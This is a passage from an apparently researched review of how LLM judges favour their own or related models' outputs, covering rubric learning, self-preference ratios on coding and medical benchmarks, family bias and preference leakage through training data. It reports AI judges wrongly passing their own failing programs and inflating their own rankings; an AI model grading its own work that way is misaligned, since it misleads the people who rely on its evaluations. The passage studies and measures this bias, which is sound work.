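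Some of these rules are stricter than ordinary practice. For example, an introduction must not give exact numerical results, but Li and colleagues give them in the introduction to another experiment in the same paper.

### Correcting a bias or recognising an author

One explanation is that Muse had overrated its own prose and Kimi, as an outsider, corrected this. The other is that the new rubric picks out model prose whether it is good or bad. The human section was supposed to win in every pair, but nobody had checked that it was better, so authorship served as the quality label. Li and colleagues compare their method to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another learns to tell them from real ones. The second network learns to identify where a sample came from, not to judge its quality. Validation on new papers does not help to choose between the explanations,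 because authorship is the label there too.

Some evidence suggests that the rubrics measure more than authorship. Kimi never saw the texts, so it could not easily have collected signs of authorship such as favourite words or punctuation. In a later experiment on stories, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model against rubrics learned in the same way. The model's rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the human text gets 10. Its average sentence also grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. A judge that scored stories on how human-like their sentences were would not have rewarded this increase in length.

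Li and colleagues also scored human papers of different quality against GPT-5.6. The gap in favour of the human text was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for poor ones. If the rubric only detected authorship, the gap should not vary with quality like this. But even the poorly written papers beat GPT-5.6, which is odd if the rubric measures quality alone. The quality ratings seem to come from Muse, which had also picked the 13 "expert" papers by rating 400 and taking the top. The story and Wikipedia experiments had outside credentials, such as Nobel and Pulitzer prizes or Wikipedia's own article reviews.

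Other evidence points towards authorship. Kimi's edited instructions to Muse begin with the requirement that the rubric separate excellent human writing from competent model completions. They penalise covering too much most heavily, and that habit is also a known mark of machine text. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) reproduces a rubric for detecting AI authorship that lists covering every sub-angle unasked as one of the signs. A capable judge could also detect authorship without such hints. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that the best current models, given a single text and a simple prompt, tell human prose from AI prose about as well as specialised detectors do. They did not test whether models use this ability when asked to grade.

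Muse's preference for its own writing, in the narrow sense, explains rather little of the reversal. Li and colleagues had other judges apply the rubrics that Kimi had tuned for Muse, and the human sections still came out ahead. The margin was 1.65 points with GPT-5.6 and 1.95 and 2.15 with two Qwen judges, compared with 2.76 with Muse. So most of the reversal comes from the rules, whichever judge applies them. The checklist may have been at fault from the start, since it would lead any judge to overrate a text that covers everything. The experiment does not measure self-preference separately.

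### What the human checks and later training add

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 27B to write paper sections that score well on the learned rubrics, then compared its sections with those of the untrained model in a small blind test. They used their own papers, so they knew the subject matter well. They preferred the trained model 16 times out of 18. Luck would produce a result that lopsided only about 0.1% of the time. In a similar small blind test on stories, they preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20.

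This is good evidence that the rubrics reward something these readers like. But the readers had designed the method and knew which faults it targets, such as writing a miniature paper inside a section. Both texts in each pair also came from a model. No one asked people whether the expert's section was better than Muse's, and the objective depends on that being true.

After the first round of training, Li and colleagues learned a second rubric against the newly trained model, trained again, and learned a third. The table gives a GPT-5.6 judge's scores on all three rubrics, scaled so that the human sections get 10.

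| Writer | First rubric | Second rubric | Third rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| The same, after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| The same, after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

Muse scores well below the human experts on the first rubric, which was learned against Muse's writing, but well above them on the second, which was learned against the trained Qwen model. The two rubrics cannot both be measuring overall quality. Each seems to capture whatever separates the experts from the model it was learned against. That difference can be a real fault, and the first round of training may have fixed one fault and introduced another. Li and colleagues rank writers by their worst score on the three rubrics, so a model cannot win by doing well on only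 one. But the human sections' worst score is always 10, because they get 10 on every rubric by definition.

### Tests that would decide

A test for self-preference would have Muse score its own texts and a third model's texts of similar quality, using both the old rubric and the new one. If Kimi's edits corrected a bias towards Muse's prose, Muse's scores should fall and the third model's should stay roughly the same. If the new rubric marks down model prose in general, both should fall. The published scores cover only part of this test, because they come from GPT-5.6 rather than Muse and start after the edits. On the first rubric, every untrained model scores below the human sections, and Muse is second from last, just ahead of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. This may mean that the rubric penalises Muse's habits in particular, or that Muse is worse than the others at leaving things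 out.

Scoring human texts with model-like traits would show which trait the rubric responds to. Desai and colleagues separate the source of a text's ideas, including what it covers and how it is organised, from the source of its wording. Either can be human or AI, which gives four kinds of text. For this experiment, a model could reword an expert's section without changing what it covers, and a person could write a section in their own words from a model's outline. The reworded expert section should lose points if the rubric responds to model wording, and the person's section should lose points if it responds to a model's choice of content.

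The reworded texts are easy to produce, and *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, already pairs human content with model rewriting. Texts that express AI ideas in human prose take human labour, and they made up only 50 of the 36,427 documents that Desai and colleagues analysed.

Neither test shows whether the trait is a fault. Finding out would require experts in each paper's field to rate the human and model sections without knowing who wrote them. The paper's own authors could not be raters, since they would recognise their section. The analysis should then compare the rubric's scores with the experts' ratings separately for the human sections and the model sections. Authorship is the same throughout each group, so it cannot explain any agreement there. Pairs in which the experts prefer the model's section would be especially useful, because a judge of quality and a judge of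 authorship should disagree on them.

### Why one outside proposer is not enough

Kimi was well placed to be impartial. Its edits could not benefit Moonshot's models, because none of them wrote any of the graded texts and a numerical gap decided which version to keep. But the main run did not compare Kimi with a proposer related to the judge. Kimi had an objective that specified which section ought to win, and Muse's one-line reasons showed what the judge was rewarding. Any capable model with the same information, including another Meta model, might have written the same rules.

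Li and colleagues tried other proposers in a side experiment, with three seeds each. Kimi and Claude Opus 5 both reached a positive gap, while Muse had trouble improving its own rubrics. They take this as a sign that weaker proposers do worse, but a blind spot for its own prose is an equally plausible explanation. Muse was the only proposer from the judge's family, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ability from that of family. Outside models can also differ greatly from each other. In the published comparison of rubrics tuned for the Muse judge, Kimi's reached a gap of 2.76 on paper sections and Opus's only 0.81.

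## Self-preference when the criteria can be checked

Kimi's edits changed which texts Muse preferred, but nobody had established which texts were better. Mathematics, code and simple formatting rules avoid this problem because a program can check the answers. If a judge still overrates its own work there, vague wording can't be the whole cause, and a clearer rubric is unlikely to fix the bias completely.

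### Recognition, familiarity and merit

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between unlabelled summaries. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their preferences for their own added up to more than 100%, so they could not both be right. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in proportion. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

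Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that a judge can favour its own writing without recognising it, because the writing has low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for it. Judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the judges had written them.

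Summaries have no single right answer, so it is hard to say how much of a judge's preference for its own is deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and coding instead. Eleven judges compared their answers with those of the same seven models, and the main measures used only questions that exactly one of the two had answered correctly. (*Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied open-ended tasks, with the votes of other models in place of a right answer.)

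When strong judges voted for their own answers, they were mostly right. On the mathematics problems, about 97% of the votes Qwen2.5 72B cast for itself were correct. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose that in 100 pairs with exactly one right answer, its own was right in 96, and it always chose itself in those. If it also chose itself in 86% of the other four, about 97% of its votes for itself would be correct.

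Even the 86% does not prove favouritism, because a judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% probability of being the better one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points less than other models'. When Roytburg and colleagues added this control to four earlier studies, only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

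### Twelve judges with yes-or-no criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins make a similar comparison for judges that follow a rubric. Twelve models from five families wrote answers and judged everyone's answers, one yes-or-no criterion at a time. The criteria came from three benchmarks:

- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and a program checks whether an answer follows them.
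- LiveCodeBench tests programming. Pombal and colleagues used 177 problems with 5,685 tests, and each test became a criterion. Running the code gives the true result, but the judge has to predict it from reading.
- HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people, some of them about matters such as tone. It has no ground truth for these answers, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges, one from each family.

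Their measure starts with the criteria that an answer fails. For a judge J and a model G that writes answers, let O(J, G) be the share of G's failures that J wrongly marks as passes. The self-preference ratio is

R(J) = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over all models G outside J's family.

A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with its own failures as with those of unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient with all models therefore does not count as biased.

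GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests on LiveCodeBench. As judge, GPT-5 marked 128 (38.0%) of these failures as passes. It did the same for only 1.9% of an unrelated model's failures on average, so its ratio is about 0.380/0.019, or 20. The table gives the ratios for all twelve judges, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 [1.00, 1.06] | 1.54 [1.38, 1.73] | 1.16 [1.14, 1.17] |
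| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 [0.95, 1.11] | 0.97 [0.93, 1.01] | 1.03 [1.01, 1.05] |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 [1.02, 1.14] | 1.03 [0.97, 1.08] | 1.10 [1.08, 1.12] |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 [0.91, 1.20] | 1.17 [1.14, 1.20] | 0.80 [0.79, 0.82] |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 [0.98, 1.27] | 1.34 [1.30, 1.38] | 0.71 [0.69, 0.73] |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 [0.92, 1.20] | 2.21 [2.03, 2.42] | 0.96 [0.95, 0.98] |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 [0.93, 1.15] | 1.08 [0.99, 1.18] | 1.06 [1.04, 1.08] |
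| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 [1.11, 1.48] | 0.83 [0.62, 1.07] | 1.12 [1.07, 1.18] |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 [0.81, 1.85] | 5.97 [4.91, 7.18] | 1.00 [0.94, 1.06] |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 [0.48, 2.53] | 20.15 [16.57, 24.58] | 1.54 [1.44, 1.64] |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 [0.88, 1.44] | 1.71 [1.57, 1.85] | 0.90 [0.86, 0.93] |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 [0.64, 1.32] | 1.78 [1.58, 1.99] | 0.93 [0.86, 1.01] |

Self-preference persisted under objective criteria, though not for every judge. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve ratios are clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven are above 1, but only clearly so for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. The IFEval figures for the best models are imprecise because these models made few mistakes. GPT-5, for example, failed only 32 criteria and wrongly passed itself on seven of them.

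The intervals for LiveCodeBench are probably too narrow because Pombal and colleagues treated every test as independent. Each problem has about 32 tests, and one faulty program can fail many of them. GPT-5's 337 failures equal the number of tests in about ten problems, so a few misjudged programs could account for much of its ratio.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100 relative to its treatment of other models, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Both Llama judges and Claude Haiku have ratios clearly below 1, meaning they passed a smaller share of their own failures than of unrelated models' failures. But Llama 4 Scout still gave itself a bonus of 2.6 points, and Claude Haiku about 1 point. The vote that set the reference included each judge's own family, which can hide bias. When Pombal and colleagues removed the judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio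 rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

### A ratio of 20 and two points of credit

A ratio can be large because a judge rarely makes mistakes about other models. The published counts also show how much undeserved credit each judge gave itself on LiveCodeBench. I calculated the last column of this table by taking the number of its own failures that each judge wrongly passed, subtracting the number it would have passed at its rate for unrelated models, and dividing by all 5,685 tests.

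| Judge | Own failures | Wrongly passed | Rate for own failures | Rate for unrelated models | Ratio | Extra credit in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 337 | 128 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 578 | 115 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 853 | 253 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,849 | 532 | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,095 | 1,629 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 |

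GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave themselves about the same extra credit, although one's ratio is eleven times the other's. Llama 4 Maverick gave itself more than three times as much extra credit as either. The extra credit matters more for a leaderboard because it moves a model up the ranking, while the ratio is better for finding a judge that treats its own work differently. Neither figure counts correct work marked as wrong, an error that could also favour the judge.

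GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than a weaker model's. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was then 12.3 against Qwen3 235B (interval 6.5 to 39.0) and 5.5 against Claude Sonnet (3.1 to 12.8). The bias is smaller in this comparison but still large.

However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote its program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges the result. It would then approve its own mistake and catch Claude's without favouring its own work. The effect on the scores is the same as that of self-preference, but the remedy is different. Telling the judge to be impartial would not correct its misreading, but having it work through the test input might.

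The evidence for the explanations from 2024 is mixed here. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. This fits the explanation that judges favour work they recognise as their own, though a model might also be more likely to claim a program that looks correct to it. On IFEval, the ratios were close, at 1.16 and 1.09, and their intervals overlap. Familiarity explained less, since judges still had a ratio of 1.48 for their own programs among those with the lowest perplexity.

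### More reasoning and more judges

More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval, as it should have if self-preference came from hasty judgement. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort, 1.48 with medium and 1.60 with high, and the intervals are far too wide to show a trend. Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at low effort or above, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to between 1.55 and 1.63.

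Chen and colleagues report the opposite, that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. The two findings may be compatible because the measures differ. Chen and colleagues count how often a judge picks its own wrong answer, while the ratio compares this error with errors about other models. If reasoning lowered a judge's error rate from 36% to 20% on its own failures and from 36% to 12% on other models' failures, the judge would improve on both, but its ratio would rise from 1 to 1.67. Roytburg and colleagues, using their control for equally wrong answers, found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias.

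Using several judges worked better. Pombal and colleagues formed a committee from Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and took the majority verdict on each criterion. The table compares each member's ratio with the committee's ratio for that member's answers.

| Member | IFEval, alone | IFEval, committee | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
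| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

On IFEval, the committee was at least as accurate as each of its members. The ratio fell for three members and barely changed for the other two, but none of the changes is statistically clear. On LiveCodeBench, four of the five ratios fell clearly, and GPT-5's fell by about 80%.

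The committee's ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 probably reflects more than GPT-5's own vote. A wrong pass needed three votes, so at least two judges from other families had to make the same mistake. Much of the rest of the ratio may be due to GPT-5's errors being hard to spot. The committee may have been so strict with Gemma and Llama because their failures were more obvious. The judges also share some errors, as they tended to wrongly pass the same criteria among those that every model had failed.

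It is less clear which judges to put on a committee. Pombal and colleagues attribute the reduction in self-preference mainly to the members' accuracy and, to a lesser extent, to mixing model families. But the regression behind this claim predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the committee's ratio, and it links higher member accuracy to higher ratios. It therefore doesn't show which committees reduce self-preference, though comparing the committees' own majority verdicts would.

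### Hidden names in a medical ranking

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues tested newer models on questions without a checkable answer. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers. For each answer,

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

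First place is rank 1, so a positive value means that a judge ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. The subtraction compares ranks of the same answer, so a model doesn't get a positive bias merely for writing well.

Self-preference averaged 1.22 places but varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did, compared with 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, so most of those wins don't count as bias.

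The judges normally scored each answer on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness before ranking. When Ansari and colleagues removed these criteria for 100 of the questions, the bias was 1.26 places (interval 1.16 to 1.36), about the same as with them. They conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. Their test is too weak to support such a general conclusion. The criteria were broad, and the rubric had little chance of changing the outcome because the instructions told judges that the ranking need not follow the scores.

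The study also has no physician ratings yet. A judge may disagree with the panel about its own answer because it has correct information that the others lack, or because the same error affects both its answer and its judgement. Answer Rank Bias measures how far a judge departs from the panel in its own favour, but not whether the judge or the panel is right.

In a further test on 200 questions, Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The bias fell by about 8%, from 1.24 places to 1.15 (difference 0.094, interval 0.040 to 0.148). Claude Opus was the only individual judge with a statistically clear fall.

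Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard. The bias was slightly larger when the judges saw no names. An answer's wording, layout, choice of evidence and underlying medical beliefs also connect it to its author, and these remain in the text. The bias appeared even though the judges were instructed not to guess which model had written an answer.

Labels can influence a judge even when they are false. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries, and on one of their two news collections GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred the summary wrongly labelled as their own. Llama 2 showed no clear change. Leaving names out is therefore a reasonable precaution, but a judge may still favour its own writing even when the names are hidden.

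### Reducing the bias with a prompt

A change to the prompt can sometimes reduce self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues had twenty models answer 100 general questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equally good one, whichever came first. They subtracted how often it chose a given answer from another model over an equally good answer from a third model.

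Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, and nine clearly favoured other models' answers. Telling judges to be more critical of their own style would therefore make some of them worse.

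For four of the models with a strong positive bias, Yang and colleagues replaced the judge's single overall choice with five separate choices, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of the five won. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one overall impression more easily than five separate comparisons. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the models remained about as good at telling clearly better answers from worse ones. Asking for an explanation before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes raised it slightly.

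Most of the average improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, to about 0.09. The other three models must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the overall average was calculated. The quality scores came from two other models, so a judge might be right to see a difference in quality within some of the pairs that counted as ties.

A proposer could have written this change, since it alters only the judge's instructions and output format. Other findings suggest smaller edits. On HealthBench, the odds of a judge overrating its own answer were about 8% higher for negative criteria, which describe a fault, than for positive ones, so a proposer could reword some of the negative criteria. It could also drop criteria on which judges often disagree, since doing so reduced self-preference on IFEval. If the judge compares whole answers, the proposer could have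 it check one answer at a time against a list, because Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in pairwise comparison.

Making the criteria more precise is less promising, because "no commas" is already as clear as a criterion can be, and the remaining errors come from how the judge applies it. Adding judges from other model families and running the code are more dependable remedies, but the proposer can't do either.

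An edit that reduces self-preference might barely change overall agreement, which is the usual test for keeping an edit. GPT-5 was right on 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts despite its ratio of 20. It wrongly passed its own programs 128 times, and correcting all of those errors would change only about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts. The same test could accept an edit that raises accuracy on other models' programs but leaves the self-preference in place. Claude Sonnet's accuracy and ratio rose together when it used more reasoning, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

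None of these studies shows that an optimised rubric would fail. Pombal and colleagues used fixed prompts, and on IFEval the judge gave only a verdict and was not told to quote the offending words or check the answer step by step. Nobody showed a proposer the cases where the judge had wrongly passed its own answers and asked the proposer to reduce those errors. Yang and colleagues designed their prompt to reduce the bias, but they wrote it by hand and tried only one version. Kimi's edits for Muse come closest to an optimised attempt, but they were made for a different purpose.

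## Preference for related models: judge panels and preference leakage

Even if a developer stops judges from grading their own answers, a judge may still grade answers from a model in the same family or one trained on the judge's outputs. Researchers have measured favouritism towards both kinds of model, and its size depends a good deal on the models involved.

### Four families judge each other

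Awuni and colleagues had models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families answer 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts in total. An answer got full credit if the judge chose it both times and half credit if the judge switched.

To test whether a judge favors its own model family, it is fairer to compare different judges on the same answers than to compare the credit one judge gives to different families. The second comparison makes the Qwen judge look very biased, but Qwen also wrote the best answers. The last column of the table gives the results of the second comparison, partly calculated from the published figures.

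| Family | Credit from its own judge | Credit from the other judges | Difference in points (95% interval) | Own judge: own family minus other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) | 16.0 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) | 5.6 |

The average difference is 6.7 points (interval 5.3 to 8.4). This slightly overstates how much a related judge adds, because the other three judges aren't neutral. When the Qwen judge compares a Yi answer with a Qwen answer, any bias toward Qwen lowers Yi's score. If every judge adds b points to its own family, each of the other judges subtracts b points from a given family in one of that family's three pairings, or b/3 on average. The measured difference is then b + b/3, so b is about 5 points.

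Some of this apparent favouritism may have other causes. A judge that chose at random would give every family 50%. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7%, so its apparent preference for Yi could mean that it was worse at spotting weak answers. The Qwen judge was the most consistent when the order of the answers changed, so it could have given Qwen more credit because it was better at recognising the strongest family's answers. Gemma is the clearest exception, because other judges gave its answers less than half the credit and its own judge gave them more than half, which random choice can't produce.

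### The family coefficient

Awuni and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts an answer's credit, with a term for whether the judge and the answer come from the same model family. This term's coefficient was 0.270 without controls. It was 0.301 when they controlled for the families' overall strength, similarity of style, answer length and type of prompt, and included separate terms for each judge and family. They don't report a confidence interval for the second coefficient, but their standard errors imply one of roughly 0.23 to 0.37.

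The coefficient is in log-odds, so 0.301 means a related judge multiplies an answer's odds by e^0.301, or about 1.35. If unrelated judges split the credit evenly between two answers, each answer has odds of 1. A related judge raises one answer's odds to 1.35, which is 57% of the credit. If an answer gets 30% of the credit from unrelated judges, a related judge raises its odds from 0.43 to 0.58, which is 37% of the credit.

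The controls are a weaker test than they seem. All four judges saw the same answers, so related judges did not have better answers to grade, and adjusting for the families' strength could hardly change the result. The controls also allow judges to differ in average generosity but not in how strongly they respond to quality, so they don't rule out discernment as an explanation. In a subset of 248 comparisons with human labels, adding the human verdict raised the family term's coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. This makes it less likely that the term is a proxy for quality, although the labels were noisy.

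Familiarity seems to account for much of the effect. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability the judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. On average, a judge gave each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability if the text came from its own family. When they added this measure to the regression, the family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In the even-split example, the related judge would give 53% of the credit instead of 57%.

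This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a new term is added, even without any causal link, and a shared style could make text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. Testing for a causal effect would require varying predictability while holding quality fixed.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the judges often favored whichever answer came first. They chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Splitting the credit between the two answers in those pairs removes the position bias but also hides any family preference. Among the remaining pairs, the difference was 21 points, but they are not a representative sample, and the Qwen judge has more weight in them because it was more consistent. Without the Qwen judge, the main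 estimate falls to 3.7 points.

### Favour through training data

Preference leakage can occur even when the judge and the graded model come from different companies. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, look at cases where one model (the generator) writes training data for another (the student), and a model related to the generator then judges the student. They distinguish three relationships between generator and judge:

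- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either because developers trained it further from the other's weights or because it learned from the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's answers. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

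The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on their two students. Let W₁₁ be student 1's win rate according to its own generator, and W₁₂ its win rate according to the other judge. A₁ is the average of the two. With the same quantities for student 2,

leakage = ½ · [(W₁₁ − A₁)/A₁ + (W₂₂ − A₂)/A₂].

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers a 55.1% win rate, while Gemini gave it 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the judges' win rates for one student, here 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points.

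| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores are averages over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. If each judge favoured its own student, GPT-4o and Llama should also disagree about their students, but they hardly do. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, so neither puts the other's student at a disadvantage. The score doesn't show which judge in a pair is biased, because it includes no outside standard of quality. When three people compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions, Gemini favoured its own students most relative to the human judgments, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

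Li and colleagues tested the other relationships with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and Mistral students.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts for both generations | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts for the second generation | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance runs, the first student wrote the training data for a second student, so the judge's style passed through two rounds of training, with little loss. The judges that replaced the generators were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same-series runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro in the different-series runs. A rough calculation that treats verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 2.8% for a different series could be noise. The 8.9% for the same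 series probably isn't, although each setting seems to have used only one training run.

Judges also have difficulty detecting leakage. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama to identify their own students' answers, and they did about as well as guessing, or worse. A small trained classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer in 82.4% of cases. The students had evidently picked up recognisable habits, and a judge can respond to these without identifying their source.

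Two later studies are relevant to parts of this result, but neither repeats the experiment. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), student models acquired some of their teachers' values after training only on their answers to ordinary tasks, so training data can pass on more than style. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge to train ranking models and another to test them. A large model trained directly on the first judge's output scored 0.577 when tested by the second, while a smaller model trained on the large model's output scored 0.771. The researchers suspect that the large model had copied quirks of the first judge.

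### From training data to instructions

The judge uses the proposer's rubric, which doesn't change the graded models. If those models already exist, editing the rubric can't create preference leakage in the strict sense, though the judge may already favour some of them because of the data they were trained on.

Li and colleagues come closest to testing instructions when they compare three ways for a student to learn from a generator. Training on the generator's answers gave the 23.6% score above. When the student instead saw four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7%, so reading a related model's text without training on it caused no measurable leakage. But those examples went to the model being evaluated, whereas a proposer's text goes to the judge. The experiment also did not measure how often proposers write rules that reward their own family's habits.

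The third method matters if a developer later trains a model against the edited judge. Each generator chose the better of two existing answers to each prompt, and the student trained on those choices. The student therefore learned the generator's preferences without seeing any answers the generator wrote. The score was 5.2%, small and close to the margin of error. Training against an edited judge would pass on the rubric in a similar way, but an optimiser can push a model much further towards the rubric than this training on a fixed set of answers can.

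To find out which habits the judges were favouring, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers. For GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Qwen removed differences of style, and to 9.8% when it removed differences of format. For Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change. Any rewriting by Qwen also replaces some of the original wording, and there was no neutral rewrite for comparison, so the figures don't isolate the effect of each habit precisely. They do suggest taking a second look at lines of a proposed rubric that reward tone or layout the user did not ask for.

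A proposer could also add a warning against favouritism to the rubric. Li and colleagues tested such a warning with GPT-4 as judge, on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without the warning and 18.3 with it. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. The best method, which estimated the bias on similar labelled examples and corrected the judge's output, reduced it to 7.3. The proposer can't make that correction by rewording the rubric.

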